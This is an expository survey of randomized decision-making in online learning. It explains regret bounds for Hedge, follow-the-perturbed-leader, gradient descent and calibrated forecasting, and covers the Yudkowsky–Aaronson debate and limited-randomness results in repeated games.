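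Lee and colleagues use Exp3-IX to decide whether a language model should answer a question or reply "I don't know". The model answers if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and each possible threshold is an action. Users rate the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down but don't supply the correct answer, so this is a bandit problem.

If the model answered, however, every threshold at or below its confidence score would have produced the same answer, so the user's rating applies to all of them. If it abstained, every threshold above the score would also have made it abstain. Each round therefore reveals the losses of a group of thresholds, and the algorithm can divide these losses by the group's probability, which is much larger than that of a single threshold. Since there are only two groups, the factor of K from summing the squared estimates becomes 2. Lee and colleagues prove a regret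 of order √(T ln K), the same as with full feedback.

### When looking costs a round

Feedback can also be scarcer than in a bandit problem. In an example from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, the decision-maker guesses heads or tails in each round but isn't told whether the guess was right. It can see the outcome only by giving up the round and accepting a loss of 1.

The decision-maker can toss a biased coin in each round to decide whether to look, and use Hedge on the outcomes it sees. Looking m times loses up to m points. The regret from the remaining rounds is of order T/√m, since a sample of m outcomes leaves an error of about 1/√m per round. The two losses balance when m is of order T^(2/3), which is about 464 for 10,000 rounds, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that no rule achieves a lower order of regret in this game. The looks must be unpredictable, because an adversary who could foresee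 them could show heads in those rounds and tails in all the others.

If the feedback never distinguishes between two outcomes that call for different actions, randomization can't keep regret low. Suppose the decision-maker must guess heads or tails and never sees the outcome. It behaves the same way whether the outcome is always heads or always tails. In each round, its probabilities of being wrong in these two cases add up to 1, so over 10,000 rounds its expected loss is at least 5,000 in one of them, while the best single action has no loss.

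## 1957 and 2003 to 2026: adding noise to the leader, or dividing the decision

Hedge keeps a weight for every action, which becomes impractical when there are billions of actions. Hannan's 1957 method needs no weights. It adds random noise to the totals before picking the leader. Kalai and Vempala revived this idea in the early 2000s. They had already written up their version when Sergiu Hart pointed them to Hannan's paper. They admit they did not understand Hannan's complicated analysis, and they give a much shorter proof.

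The method is now called follow-the-perturbed-leader. For a chosen noise level M, each round goes like this:

1. For every action, draw a random number between 0 and M, with all values equally likely.
2. Add this number to the action's total past loss.
3. Play the action with the smallest sum.

If M is 70.7 and A leads B by 10 points, the rule plays A with 63 percent probability. If A leads by more than 70.7 points, the noise can't reverse the order, so the rule always plays A.

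On the alternating sequence, where follow-the-leader has a regret of about 5,000, the leader starts each round from round 2 onward half a point ahead and then loses 1 point. With M = 70.7, the rule picks the leader with probability about 0.507. Its expected loss over 10,000 rounds is 5,070, compared with 4,999.5 for always choosing B, so its expected regret is about 71.

### The proof in two steps

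The first step analyzes an imaginary rule that sees the current round's losses before it chooses, then plays the leader, meaning the action with the smallest total loss including that round. Induction on the number of rounds shows that this rule has no regret. After one round this holds because the rule picked the action with the smallest loss. Suppose it holds after T − 1 rounds, and let i be the leader after round T. The rule's loss over the first T − 1 rounds is at most the smallest total at that point, so it is at most i's total over those rounds. In round T the rule plays i, so its loss over all T rounds is at most i's total, which is the smallest of any action.

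To include the noise, suppose the decision-maker draws it once, before the game, and keeps it. This does not change the expected loss against an oblivious adversary, because the noise in any single round has the same distribution either way. The noise then works like the losses of an extra round 0. Counting round 0, the imaginary rule loses at most as much as the action that is best in the real rounds. In round 0, the rule loses the smallest noise value, while that action loses its own noise value. The rule's regret in the real rounds is therefore at most the difference between these two values. With two actions, one noise value averages M/2 and the smaller of two averages M/3, so the expected difference is M/6.

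The second step compares the imaginary rule with the real one, which doesn't know the current losses. Only the difference between the two losses affects the choice, so we can subtract the smaller loss from both. One action then has a loss of at most 1 and the other a loss of 0. Including these losses changes the choice only if the difference between the two noise values falls in a particular interval of length at most 1. The probability of this is at most 1/M. The real rule therefore loses at most 1/M more than the imaginary one in each round, on average, and the two steps together give

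expected regret ≤ M/6 + T/M.

### How much noise to add

More noise makes the real rule behave more like the imaginary one, but it also makes the rule slower to recognize a better action:

| Noise range | Regret on the alternating sequence | Regret if A always loses 1 and B 0 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 488 | 2 | 1,002 |
| 0 to 70.7 | 71 | 12 | 153 |
| 0 to 245 | 21 | 41 | 82 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 5 | 167 | 177 |

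The guarantee is best at M = √(6T), or 245, where it is 82, compared with 59 for Hedge.

The value 70.7 comes from a more general theorem by Kalai and Vempala. It covers any problem in which a decision is a list of numbers, a round's losses are another list, and the cost is the sum of their products. Let D be the largest distance between two decisions (adding up the differences in every entry), R the largest cost in a round and A the largest sum of a round's losses. The expected regret is then at most

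DM + RAT/M,

which is 2√(DRAT) at the best noise level. With two actions, D is 2 and both R and A can be set to 1, so M should be √(T/2), or 70.7. The general bound is 283, which is looser than the calculation for two actions alone.

If the number of rounds is unknown, the decision-maker can follow Hannan and increase the noise in proportion to √t, where t is the current round. Kalai and Vempala show that this raises their bound by a factor of only √2.

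With many actions, the distribution of the noise matters. For a thousand actions and 10,000 rounds, the general theorem for uniform noise gives a bound of about 8,900, which is almost useless. Exponential noise, where small values are common and large ones rare, gives a much better bound. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, obtain one with a leading term of 2√(L ln K), where K is the number of actions and L is the best action's total loss. In the same game, this term is at most about 526. It is √2 times as large as the corresponding term for Hedge, and Hutter and Poland see evidence that the gap is real, not an artifact of the proof.

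The list of actions can also be infinite, such as predicting with polynomials of every degree. An infinite list may have no leader, so each action starts with a handicap that increases with its position on the list. One choice of handicaps gives action number i a complexity of 1/2 + 2 ln i, which is about 14 for the thousandth action. With a two-level version of the rule, the regret relative to any action is then of order √T times the square root of that action's complexity.

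### Billions of routes

Kalai and Vempala were mainly interested in problems with an enormous number of actions. Suppose a driver crosses a city grid of 20 by 20 blocks every day, from one corner to the opposite corner, without detours. The time for each block varies between 0 and 1 minute, and the driver learns all the times only after the trip. There are about 138 billion routes, so the version of Hedge that keeps a separate weight for each route is impractical.

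But the grid has only 840 street segments, and a route's time is the sum of its segments' times. Follow-the-perturbed-leader can therefore add noise to the segments instead of the routes. Each day it draws a random number for each segment, adds it to that segment's total time so far, and runs an ordinary shortest-path algorithm on the sums.

The guarantee is weak at first. Here D is 80, R is 40 and A is 840, so the average regret is at most 33 minutes per trip after 10,000 trips and at most 3.3 minutes after a million.

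*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Learning* (Syrgkanis, Krishnamurthy and Schapire, 2016) applies the method to decisions that depend on circumstances. For example, a website might choose an article for each visitor based on the visitor's age and location. A policy assigns an article to every type of visitor, so 10 types and 5 articles allow almost 10 million policies. The algorithm adds an imaginary visitor of each type to the record, with random losses for each article, and then finds the policy that would have done best on the extended record. This requires 50 random numbers per round, a program that can find the best policy for a given record, and advance knowledge of which types may appear. If the only feedback is whether the visitor clicked on the article shown, the regret grows like T^(3/4), which is slower than T but faster than the √T of methods that track every policy.

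### Fresh noise and reused noise

Against an oblivious adversary, drawing the noise once is enough to control the expected loss, but the regret varies widely between games. Suppose the decision-maker faces the alternating sequence and draws the two noise values, each between 0 and 70.7, only once. If they differ by more than half a point, the rule sticks with one action from round 2 onward and has almost no regret. If they differ by less, which happens with a probability of 1.4 percent, the rule switches every round and has a regret of about 5,000. The average regret is again about 71. With fresh noise in every round, the regret varies around 71 with a standard deviation of about 50 points.

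An adaptive adversary can make the bad case happen every time if the decision-maker reuses its noise. Suppose B's noise exceeds A's by 30.3, so the rule plays A until A's total is more than 30.3 points above B's. The adversary doesn't know this number, but it can find it closely enough by giving A a loss of 1 in every round until the rule switches to B, which happens in round 32. The adversary then knows that the threshold lies between 30 and 31 points, so it can predict every later choice and give a loss of 1 to whichever action the rule is about to play. Whatever the noise, the rule incurs a loss in all but at most two of the 10,000 rounds, and its regret is about 5,000.

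This problem arises in Kalai and Vempala's follow-the-lazy-leader, a variant that coordinates the noise between rounds so that the choice rarely changes. This is useful when switching takes a lot of work. For example, a search tree stores items so that a computer can find each one with a few comparisons, and rearranging the tree before every lookup would be impractical. With 100 items and 100 million lookups, their method rearranges the tree about 100,000 times and needs, on average, at most 0.2 more comparisons per lookup than the best fixed tree. But its choices in different rounds are so closely related that an adaptive adversary can force a large regret.

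With fresh noise and full feedback, the rule's probabilities depend only on past losses, so an adaptive adversary has no advantage over an oblivious one. Hutter and Poland prove this by comparing what the two can achieve. Let G be the rule's total loss minus the limit that a theorem sets for it, and let q_t be the noise in round t. The worst that the two adversaries can do is

oblivious: max over ℓ_1, …, ℓ_T of E[G],

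adaptive: max over ℓ_1 of E_{q_1} max over ℓ_2 of E_{q_2} … max over ℓ_T of E_{q_T}[G].

In the second line, the adversary picks each round's losses after seeing the earlier noise. But the rule's loss in a round depends only on the losses up to that round and on that round's noise. By round T, the earlier noise has affected only losses that the rule has already incurred. Those add the same amount to G whatever ℓ_T is, so the best choice of ℓ_T doesn't depend on the earlier noise. The same argument applies to each earlier round in turn, working back from T, so the two lines are equal.

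This argument fails under bandit feedback, where the rule's past choices determine which losses it observes. Poland, in *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits*, avoids this problem with an imaginary second rule that draws its noise once and never plays, so the adversary can't react to it. In each round, the imaginary rule has the same expected loss as the real one on the losses the adversary chose, so its regret can be bounded in the usual way. If the real rule learns only from rounds set aside for exploration, its regret is of order T^(2/3), whereas earlier work had reached only about T^(3/4) against adaptive adversaries. Using every observation reduces this to √T but requires knowing the rule's probability of making each choice, and estimating these probabilities takes on the order of t² log t random samples in round t.

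### Splitting one unit between two actions

Poland allows one exception to the need for randomization, when decisions come from a continuous range and losses are convex. A loss is convex if the loss of a weighted average of two decisions is never greater than the same weighted average of their losses.

Suppose a farmer has one field and two crops, A and B, and sows a share x of the field with A and the rest with B. If the crops have losses ℓ(A) and ℓ(B) per field, the farmer loses

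xℓ(A) + (1 − x)ℓ(B).

This equals the expected loss of someone who sows the whole field with A with probability x. The farmer can therefore use Hedge's probabilities as shares of the field. The regret over 10,000 seasons is then certain to be at most 59, even though the farmer doesn't randomize.

Zinkevich's *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (2003) was motivated by production problems in which a producer learns what the goods are worth only after making them. Kakade's *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent* describes the general game. In each round, the learner chooses a point from a convex set. Nature then chooses a convex cost function, and the learner incurs the cost and sees the whole function.

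Zinkevich's method is gradient descent, which moves the decision a small step in the direction that would have reduced the last round's loss. For the farmer, the update is

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηg_t, where g_t = ℓ_t(A) − ℓ_t(B),

and η is the step size. If the result is below 0 or above 1, the farmer uses 0 or 1 instead. In the three-round example from the beginning, with η = 0.25, the shares of A are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.35. The total loss is 1.37, almost the same as Hedge's 1.36.

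The proof follows the squared distance between x_t and the best fixed share u. After one step,

(x_{t+1} − u)² ≤ (x_t − u)² − 2ηg_t(x_t − u) + η²g_t².

The product g_t(x_t − u) is the farmer's regret in round t. A round with a large regret therefore moves the share closer to u, and this can't go on for long because the distance is never negative. Rearranging the inequality and adding it up over all rounds gives

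regret ≤ (x_1 − u)²/(2η) + ηT/2.

If x_1 = 1/2, the first term is at most 1/(8η). With η = 0.005 and 10,000 rounds, each term is at most 25, so the regret is at most 50. For other convex losses, g_t is the slope of the loss at x_t, and the same proof works because a convex function never falls below its tangent. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) summarizes Zinkevich's result that the regret is also of order √T in several dimensions.

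With gradient descent, the farmer's share of A on the alternating sequence moves back and forth between 0.5025 and 0.4975, and the regret is about 25. Follow-the-leader fails on this sequence even when the farmer can split the field. Because losses are proportional to the shares, the split that would have done best so far is nearly always all A or all B, so the farmer swings between the two. Gradient descent avoids these swings by limiting how far the share can move in one round.

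The adversary can't single out an even split for punishment, because making A fail harms only half of the field.

Splitting doesn't help if the losses aren't convex. Suppose a shipment of machine parts is useless unless all of it arrives, and an adversary blocks one of two roads each day. Sending half by each road fails every time, while sending all of it by a randomly chosen road fails half the time.

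Whether a forecaster needs to randomize can depend on how loss is measured. Hutter and Poland consider a forecaster who predicts a bit by naming a number p between 0 and 1 and loses the distance between p and the true bit. If p = 0.7, the loss is 0.3 when the bit is 1 and 0.7 when it is 0. A forecaster who must guess 0 or 1, and guesses 1 with probability 0.7, errs with those same probabilities. This second forecaster needs a random draw to match, on average, the loss that the first can achieve with a deterministic rule.

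### When the adversary sees the current decision

Gradient descent also works against an adversary who sees the current decision before setting the losses, because its proof doesn't require the decision to be secret. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2017) calls such an adversary anticipatory. It uses the term "strong learners" for rules that have low regret against an anticipatory adversary, and "weak learners" for rules that need the current draw to stay hidden. Hedge is a strong learner if it outputs the weighted average of the actions. If it draws one of the actions instead, it is a weak learner, as is follow-the-perturbed-leader.

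Pokutta and Xu found that some published work on robust optimization had overlooked this difference. Robust optimization looks for a decision that performs well in the worst of many scenarios. In one method, follow-the-perturbed-leader picks a scenario in each round, the decision-maker finds the best decision for that scenario, and the method averages these decisions at the end. But the regret bound for the scenario-picking rule no longer holds, because the decision-maker replies after seeing the current draw.

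Their counterexample has three basic scenarios, (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1). A decision is any point in the triangle with corners (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0), and its payoff in a scenario is the sum of the products of the matching entries. The best reply to each scenario is one of the first two corners and earns at least 1. The published theorem would imply that the average of these replies earns nearly 1 in every scenario. But every weighted average of the two corners earns −0.2 or less in its worst scenario, while (0, 0) earns 0 in all three.

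### Why calibrated forecasts need randomness

A weather forecaster can announce any probability of rain, which looks like the kind of divisible decision that makes randomness unnecessary. But under the usual standard of calibration, deterministic forecasts fail completely. Let x_t be 1 if it rains on day t and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_t be the forecast. The calibration error is

Σ_α |Σ_{t: p_t = α} (x_t − p_t)|.

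The inner sum measures how much more often it rained than predicted on the days with forecast α, and the outer sum adds up the sizes of these errors.

An adversary who knows a deterministic forecaster's rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise. Every day then contributes an error of at least 1/2. Errors on days with the same forecast all have the same sign, so they can't cancel, and over 10,000 days the calibration error is at least 5,000. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, trace this impossibility result to separate 1985 notes by David Oakes and Philip Dawid. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a randomized forecaster can be calibrated whatever the weather.

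A small amount of randomness is enough. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10 percent and tracks an error for each, the number of rainy days so far minus the number predicted. The error for 0 percent can't be negative, and the error for 100 percent can't be positive. So unless some forecast has an error of zero, it has rained too often after one forecast and too seldom after the next higher one. The forecaster picks randomly between these two, with probabilities that balance their errors.

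For example, suppose the error is +6 for a forecast of 40 percent and −3 for 50 percent. The forecaster announces 40 percent with probability 1/3 and 50 percent with probability 2/3. If it rains, the sum of the squared errors over all forecasts increases by 0.69 on average, and if it stays dry, by 0.62. Announcing 40 percent with certainty would risk an increase of 7.56, and announcing 50 percent with certainty would risk 3.25. With a fine enough grid of forecasts, the randomized method keeps the sum of squares small enough that the calibration error per day shrinks toward zero.

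The best possible rate is still unknown. According to Ji and Gu, the classical methods have an expected error of order T^(2/3), and in 2025 Yuval Dagan and colleagues reduced the exponent slightly. They also proved that no forecaster can guarantee an error below order T^0.543.

### Smoothing the standard

The usual calibration error treats forecasts of 50 percent and 50.001 percent as unrelated. If half of 10,000 days are rainy and the forecast is always 50 percent, the calibration error is zero. But if the forecaster changes each forecast by a different tiny amount, every day forms its own category and the error rises to about 5,000.

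The smooth calibration error avoids this jump by giving similar forecasts similar weights. It is the largest value of

Σ_t f(p_t)(x_t − p_t)

over all functions f that take values between −1 and 1 and change by no more than their argument does. Suppose the forecaster alternates between 49 and 51 percent, while an adversary makes it rain after every forecast of 49 percent and keeps it dry after every forecast of 51 percent. Over 10,000 days the usual calibration error is 5,100. The smooth error is only 51, because f can differ by at most 0.02 between the two forecasts, so the errors nearly cancel.

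This makes deterministic forecasting possible again. Ji and Gu cite a 2025 rule by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that keeps the forecasts within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of a perfectly calibrated sequence, whatever the weather. Over 10,000 days, this limit is 201, an average of about 2 percentage points per day. The smooth calibration error is at most twice the distance, so it also grows no faster than √T.

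Fair coin flips prove that √T is the best possible rate for regret, but not for smooth error. If it has rained on 20 more days than predicted, the forecaster can bring the expected surplus back to zero by announcing 52 percent instead of 50 percent for the next 1,000 days. This correction raises the expected score of the function f(p) = 1/2 − p, but only by 0.02², or 0.0004, per day. Mingda Qiao and Letian Zheng showed in 2024 that such corrections can keep the smooth error against fair coin flips far below √T. Using a different adversary, they proved a lower bound of order T^(1/3).

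Ji and Gu close the gap with an adversary that makes corrections expensive. It tracks the surplus S of rainy days over predicted ones and makes it rain with probability

1/2 + 3S/(4√T).

Over 10,000 days, a surplus of 20 raises the chance of rain to 65 percent. To reduce the surplus, the forecaster must now announce more than 65 percent. Announcing 67 percent adds 0.0034 per day to the expected score of the same function, more than eight times as much as in the coin-flipping case. If the surplus or deficit reaches √T/3, or about 33 days, the adversary repeats the same weather until the end so that the forecaster can never reduce it. Every forecaster therefore has an expected smooth error of at least 9√T/155, which is 5.8 for 10,000 days. (Ji and Gu credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with part of the proof ideas and say that they verified the details themselves.)

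Randomizing doesn't get the forecaster below this limit, even if the adversary has to fix the weather in advance. The proof uses only four choices of f, and the largest of their four scores is a convex function of the forecasts, so replacing random forecasts with their averages can't increase this largest score on average. An oblivious adversary who knows the forecaster's rule can compute these averages, simulate the whole game against them and fix the resulting weather before the first day.

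## 2008 to 2026: the objection that a rational agent never needs a coin

Bayesian decision theory seems to give an agent no reason to randomize. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possible state of the world and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Given those probabilities, a mixed strategy's expected loss is a weighted average of the expected losses of the actions it mixes, so at least one of those actions does no worse than the mixture, and a coin is useful only for breaking ties.

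Suppose the decision-maker in matching pennies believes that the opponent will guess heads with probability 51 percent. Showing tails has an expected loss of 0.49, compared with 0.5 for tossing a fair coin. If the decision-maker believes the probability is exactly 50 percent, tossing the coin has the same expected loss as showing either side. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, quoted in Icard's *Why Be Random?* (2019), claimed that for every randomized way of doing something there is a nonrandomized way that gets better results from the same data but requires more thinking. The averaging argument supports only the weaker claim that some nonrandomized way does at least as well.

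### Worse than random

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, defended the Bayesian position in two blog posts in November 2008. *Worse Than Random* describes a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A program that repeatedly enters 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it, while one that enters random combinations needs 160,000 attempts on average. But a program that tries the combinations in order needs only about 80,000 on average. Random guessing beats the first program only because repeating a failed combination is worse than guessing, and anyone who knows this can do better than random guessing by never repeating a combination.

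Yudkowsky considers this a general pattern, with two exceptions. Finding the better method may take more work than it saves, and an intelligent opponent may be trying to predict the choice.

His second post, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, looks for a hidden reason why the randomized version of Littlestone and Warmuth's method has a better guarantee than the deterministic one. Randomizing can't help by gathering information, because the experts' weights change in the same way whatever the decision-maker predicts. It even seems to add mistakes. Suppose 70 percent of the weight is on heads in every round, and heads comes up 70 percent of the time. Following the majority is wrong in 30 percent of rounds, while predicting heads with probability 70 percent is wrong in 42 percent.

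Yudkowsky argues that the proofs concern the worst case, in which the environment can predict everything except the random bits. He imagines recording random bits from a quantum device, then giving one copy to the algorithm and another to an adversary who picks the data. The predictions are as random as before, but the better guarantee no longer holds. He therefore expects the deterministic version to do better on most real problems, as long as some experts are right more than half the time. One commenter simulated experts who made independent errors and found that the randomized version did worse on average.

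Yudkowsky also warns that a smaller upper bound on mistakes doesn't prove that an algorithm is better, since the other algorithm's bound may be loose. This is true in general, but here the worst-case gap is real, because an adversary can make any deterministic predictor wrong in every round. The copied bits violate the theorem's assumption that the adversary can't see the current draw, so they don't refute it.

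### Aaronson's hidden ones

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness never helps on average when the distribution of inputs is fixed, but argued that it can help in the worst case.

In his example, exactly a quarter of the bits in a string are 1s, and they are either all in the left half or all in the right half. An algorithm has to find out which half they are in by looking at as few bits as possible. If the string has 10,000 bits, 2,500 of them are 1s. Finding a single 1 settles the question, and so does finding 2,501 zeros in the same half, because that half then has too few bits left to hold all the 1s.

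An adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can work out where it will look first and put zeros there. After 2,500 looks, either half could still contain the 1s, so the algorithm needs at least 2,501 looks in the worst case. A randomized algorithm looks at random positions, and each has a 1/4 chance of holding a 1 however the adversary has arranged the string. The algorithm needs about four looks on average, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing more than 50, and never gives a wrong answer.

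Another commenter pointed out that a fixed search order can do just as well on average. If the 1s are in random places within a randomly chosen half, an algorithm that alternates between the halves needs about 3.5 looks. But an adversary who knows this order can place the 1s so that the algorithm needs 5,001.

Yudkowsky didn't dispute the mathematics, but he suggested replacing the term "worst case" with a description of a superintelligent adversary who can read everything in the agent's mind except the random bits. Aaronson answered that theorists don't literally believe in such an adversary. They don't claim to know which inputs the world will supply, but they assume those inputs won't depend on random bits they have generated themselves. He also favored removing randomness from algorithms, but said that this is hard and sometimes impossible.

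### When nobody knows the distribution

Bad inputs can be common even without an adversary. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, compares every item in a list with one chosen item, splits the list into smaller and larger items, and repeats this within each part. If it always chooses the first item, an already sorted list of 10,000 items takes about 50 million comparisons, because each split removes only one item. If it chooses at random, a list of that length takes about 156,000 comparisons on average, whatever its original order.

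A Bayesian programmer who expects sorted lists can handle them well without randomness by choosing the middle item instead. This version does badly on some other lists, but they may be rare. But this approach requires the programmer to know something about the lists users will supply.

Such knowledge is hard to rely on in software, because programmers combine parts that other people wrote. A program can check whether an input is a list of numbers, but it can't determine from one list whether lists usually arrive in a particular order. If one part depends on that order, every part that passes lists to it has to preserve the order. A randomized part that works well on every input doesn't impose this requirement on the rest of the system.

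Icard discusses a similar difficulty in medical trials. Suppose two of a trial's four participants have some attribute, and the researcher is certain that no other attribute could affect the outcome. The researcher should give the treatment to one participant with the attribute and one without it. Choosing two participants at random would put both people with the attribute in the same group a third of the time. But researchers rarely know every attribute that matters, and in a large trial random assignment tends to balance the unknown ones too.

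Icard accepts that an agent with a good probability for every state would not need to randomize in such cases. But an agent that runs out of time before working out these probabilities should take the best option it has found, which may be a random one.

### An opponent who models the agent

The Bayesian argument also assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. Icard notes that without this assumption, randomizing can easily be useful. In matching pennies against an opponent who knows the agent's rule, always showing heads and always showing tails each lose 1, while flipping a fair coin has an expected loss of 1/2. The coin's expected loss isn't the average of the other two losses because the opponent responds differently to each rule.

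A Bayesian can allow for this by assigning probabilities to the ways in which the opponent might respond to each rule. Suppose the opponent knows the rule with probability c, and otherwise guesses heads 60 percent of the time. Always showing tails then has an expected loss of

c + 0.4(1 − c),

while a fair coin always has an expected loss of 0.5. The coin is better if c is greater than 1/6. Yudkowsky accepts cases of this kind, and recommends playing rock, paper, scissors at random against a smarter opponent who knows how you choose.

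Assigning probabilities to the opponent's moves is no substitute for randomizing one's own. A Bayesian who assigns a probability to every sequence of 10,000 bits and always guesses the more likely next bit is deterministic, so an adversary who knows these probabilities can make every guess wrong.

Some opponents can't see the rule but are good at guessing what people will do. Icard's example is a penalty kick in football. A kicker who is inclined to shoot left may suspect that the goalkeeper expects this, and switch to the right. But the goalkeeper may have anticipated the switch too. The kicker can never settle on a probability for the goalkeeper's move by reasoning this way, but picking a side at random guarantees an even chance of shooting to the side the goalkeeper doesn't choose.

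Both sides can therefore agree on what to do once they know how much the opponent knows and who moves last, but they disagree about what to assume when they don't know. Aaronson wants a guarantee that holds for every input, while Yudkowsky thinks planning for the worst case makes little sense in an environment that isn't hostile.

### Agents with little memory

Icard's other reason to randomize applies even when there is no opponent and all the probabilities are known. Suppose a driver will pass 35 stop signs and has a 10 percent chance of a fine each time they ignore one. The driver loses 20 points for each fine, so they lose 2 points on average by ignoring a sign. Stopping wears out the brakes, and the driver loses a total of 1.1^K points for K stops. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and ignore three, for an expected loss of about 27.1 points.

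A driver who can't remember earlier stop signs can't follow this plan, because it requires counting. Without randomness, the driver must either always stop, which loses 28.1 points, or never stop, which loses 71 on average. Ignoring each sign with probability 10 percent lowers the loss to about 27.4 on average, so this driver benefits from a random device.

The averaging argument fails here because the driver makes a new draw at every sign. A single draw before the trip could only choose between always stopping and never stopping, so on average it would do no better than the better of those two. The argument still holds for a driver with enough memory to draw a list of decisions in advance and follow it.

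Icard gives a similar example from work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover in the early 1970s. An agent watches tosses of a coin that comes up heads either 99 or 90 percent of the time, with both possibilities equally likely at first. The agent has to keep guessing which bias the coin has, and can remember only its current guess.

The best deterministic method is to guess 99 percent until tails comes up, then guess 90 percent forever. This is right about 68 percent of the time after 100 tosses, but close to 50 percent after 500, because even the 99 percent coin has almost certainly produced tails by then. A randomized agent can instead return to guessing 99 percent with about 3 percent probability each time it sees heads. In the long run it is right about 77 percent of the time.

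### Secret seeds

Yudkowsky observes that the same sequence of moves can be safe if it comes from a quantum device and unsafe if it comes from a formula the opponent knows.

Most computer programs get their randomness from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. A cryptographic generator produces strings that no efficient program can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the game. This holds even if the opponent knows how the generator works, as long as the seed stays secret.

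Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, prove that a cryptographic generator is good enough for matching pennies. Suppose an efficient opponent could win noticeably more than half of the rounds against it. It would then have a noticeably better than even chance of winning some particular round. To test whether a string came from the generator, we could play the opponent against the string and check whether it wins that round. Against real coin tosses it wins exactly half the time, so a higher success rate against the generator would distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which contradicts the definition of a cryptographic generator.

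The same reasoning applies to Hedge when it uses such a generator for its draws. If an efficient adversary could raise Hedge's expected regret noticeably above the usual bound, we could use that adversary to distinguish the generator's output from truly random bits.

Cryptographic generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since no one knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, so the security of these generators depends on an assumption.

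Some popular generators don't offer this protection. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post cites the Mersenne Twister, which is fast and works well in simulations but is not secure against an adversary.

### When random bits run short

An opponent with unlimited computing power can exploit any shortage of random bits. Budinich and Fortnow describe how in matching pennies. The opponent lists every possible seed and computes the move the decision-maker would play with each. It guesses the move that most seeds produce, then eliminates the seeds that don't match the move it sees.

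If the remaining seeds are evenly divided between the two moves, the opponent has only an even chance of winning the round, but it learns one bit about the seed. If they all lead to the same move, the opponent is certain to win but learns nothing. Budinich and Fortnow show that if a win for the opponent counts as +1 point and a loss as −1, its expected points and the expected information in bits total at least 1 per round. A seed of b bits can reveal at most b bits, so over n rounds the opponent gains, on average, at least n − b points, which means the decision-maker loses at least n − b/2 rounds.

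| Random bits available | Average losses in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | at least 7,500 |
| 1,000 | at least 9,500 |
| 128 | at least 9,936 |
| 0 | 10,000 |

This limit is exact. A decision-maker with 5,000 random bits can use one in each of the first 5,000 rounds and lose half of those rounds on average. If it then plays predictably, it loses all of the remaining 5,000, for an average total of 7,500 losses.

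The fourth row shows why computing power matters. To exploit a 128-bit seed this way, the opponent would have to list about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far more than any real computer could. If one-way functions exist and both players are efficient, a seed whose length grows like any small fixed power of n is enough in long games. Under a further assumption about which problems are hard to compute, the seed length can be proportional to log n if the player can run for longer than the opponent.

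An endless game can also require only a limited number of random bits if later rounds matter less. Suppose each round counts 1 percent less than the one before. After 917 random rounds, all the remaining rounds together are worth less than 0.01 points, so the player can lose very little by being completely predictable from then on.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the results to all two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It measures randomness by entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and less for a biased one. Against an opponent with unlimited computing power, optimal play over n rounds requires n times as much entropy as optimal play in a single round. In the earlier version of matching pennies with unequal stakes, the decision-maker shows heads with probability 1/3, which takes about 0.918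 bits per round, or 9,183 bits over 10,000 rounds.

They also prove that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent could learn enough about a short seed to predict the decision-maker's moves, and so gain an advantage in any such game where neither player has a single action that is always at least as good as the others. The proof guarantees a noticeable advantage in only one round, and they leave open how much an efficient opponent could gain in total.

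Players who can gain from cooperating do not always need fresh randomness in every round. In one of Hubáček and colleagues' examples, each player can cooperate, play a form of matching pennies or punish the other player. Mutual cooperation earns both players 3 points. A player who cheats gains at most 3 extra points, but loses at least as much when the other player punishes them in every later round. Both can therefore cooperate predictably until the last round. No threat of punishment remains then, so each player tosses a single coin, which is the only random bit they need however long the game lasts.

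People may also be better at producing random bits than many early experiments suggested. People asked to write down random sequences usually include too few long runs of the same choice. But in a 1992 study by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu, which Icard cites, people played a competitive game for money, and their moves passed fairly strict statistical tests. In 2010 Ran Halprin and Moni Naor proposed using people's moves in a competitive game as a source of randomness for computers.

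## 2012 to 2026: opponents who respond to past choices

Hedge's guarantee compares its total loss with that of the best single action on the losses that actually occurred. But an opponent who responds to past choices would have set different losses if the decision-maker had played one action throughout, so a rule can have low regret and still do badly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs that correspond to losses of 0.4 each for mutual cooperation and 0.8 each for mutual defection. An opponent who plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the decision-maker's previous move.

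A decision-maker who always defects loses about 8,000 over 10,000 rounds. Its regret is zero, because the opponent defected in every round after the first, and cooperating with a defector loses more than the 0.8 lost by defecting. But a decision-maker who always cooperated would have lost only 4,000, because the opponent would have cooperated too. Hedge has the same problem, since defecting has the lower loss in every round, so Hedge soon defects almost every time.

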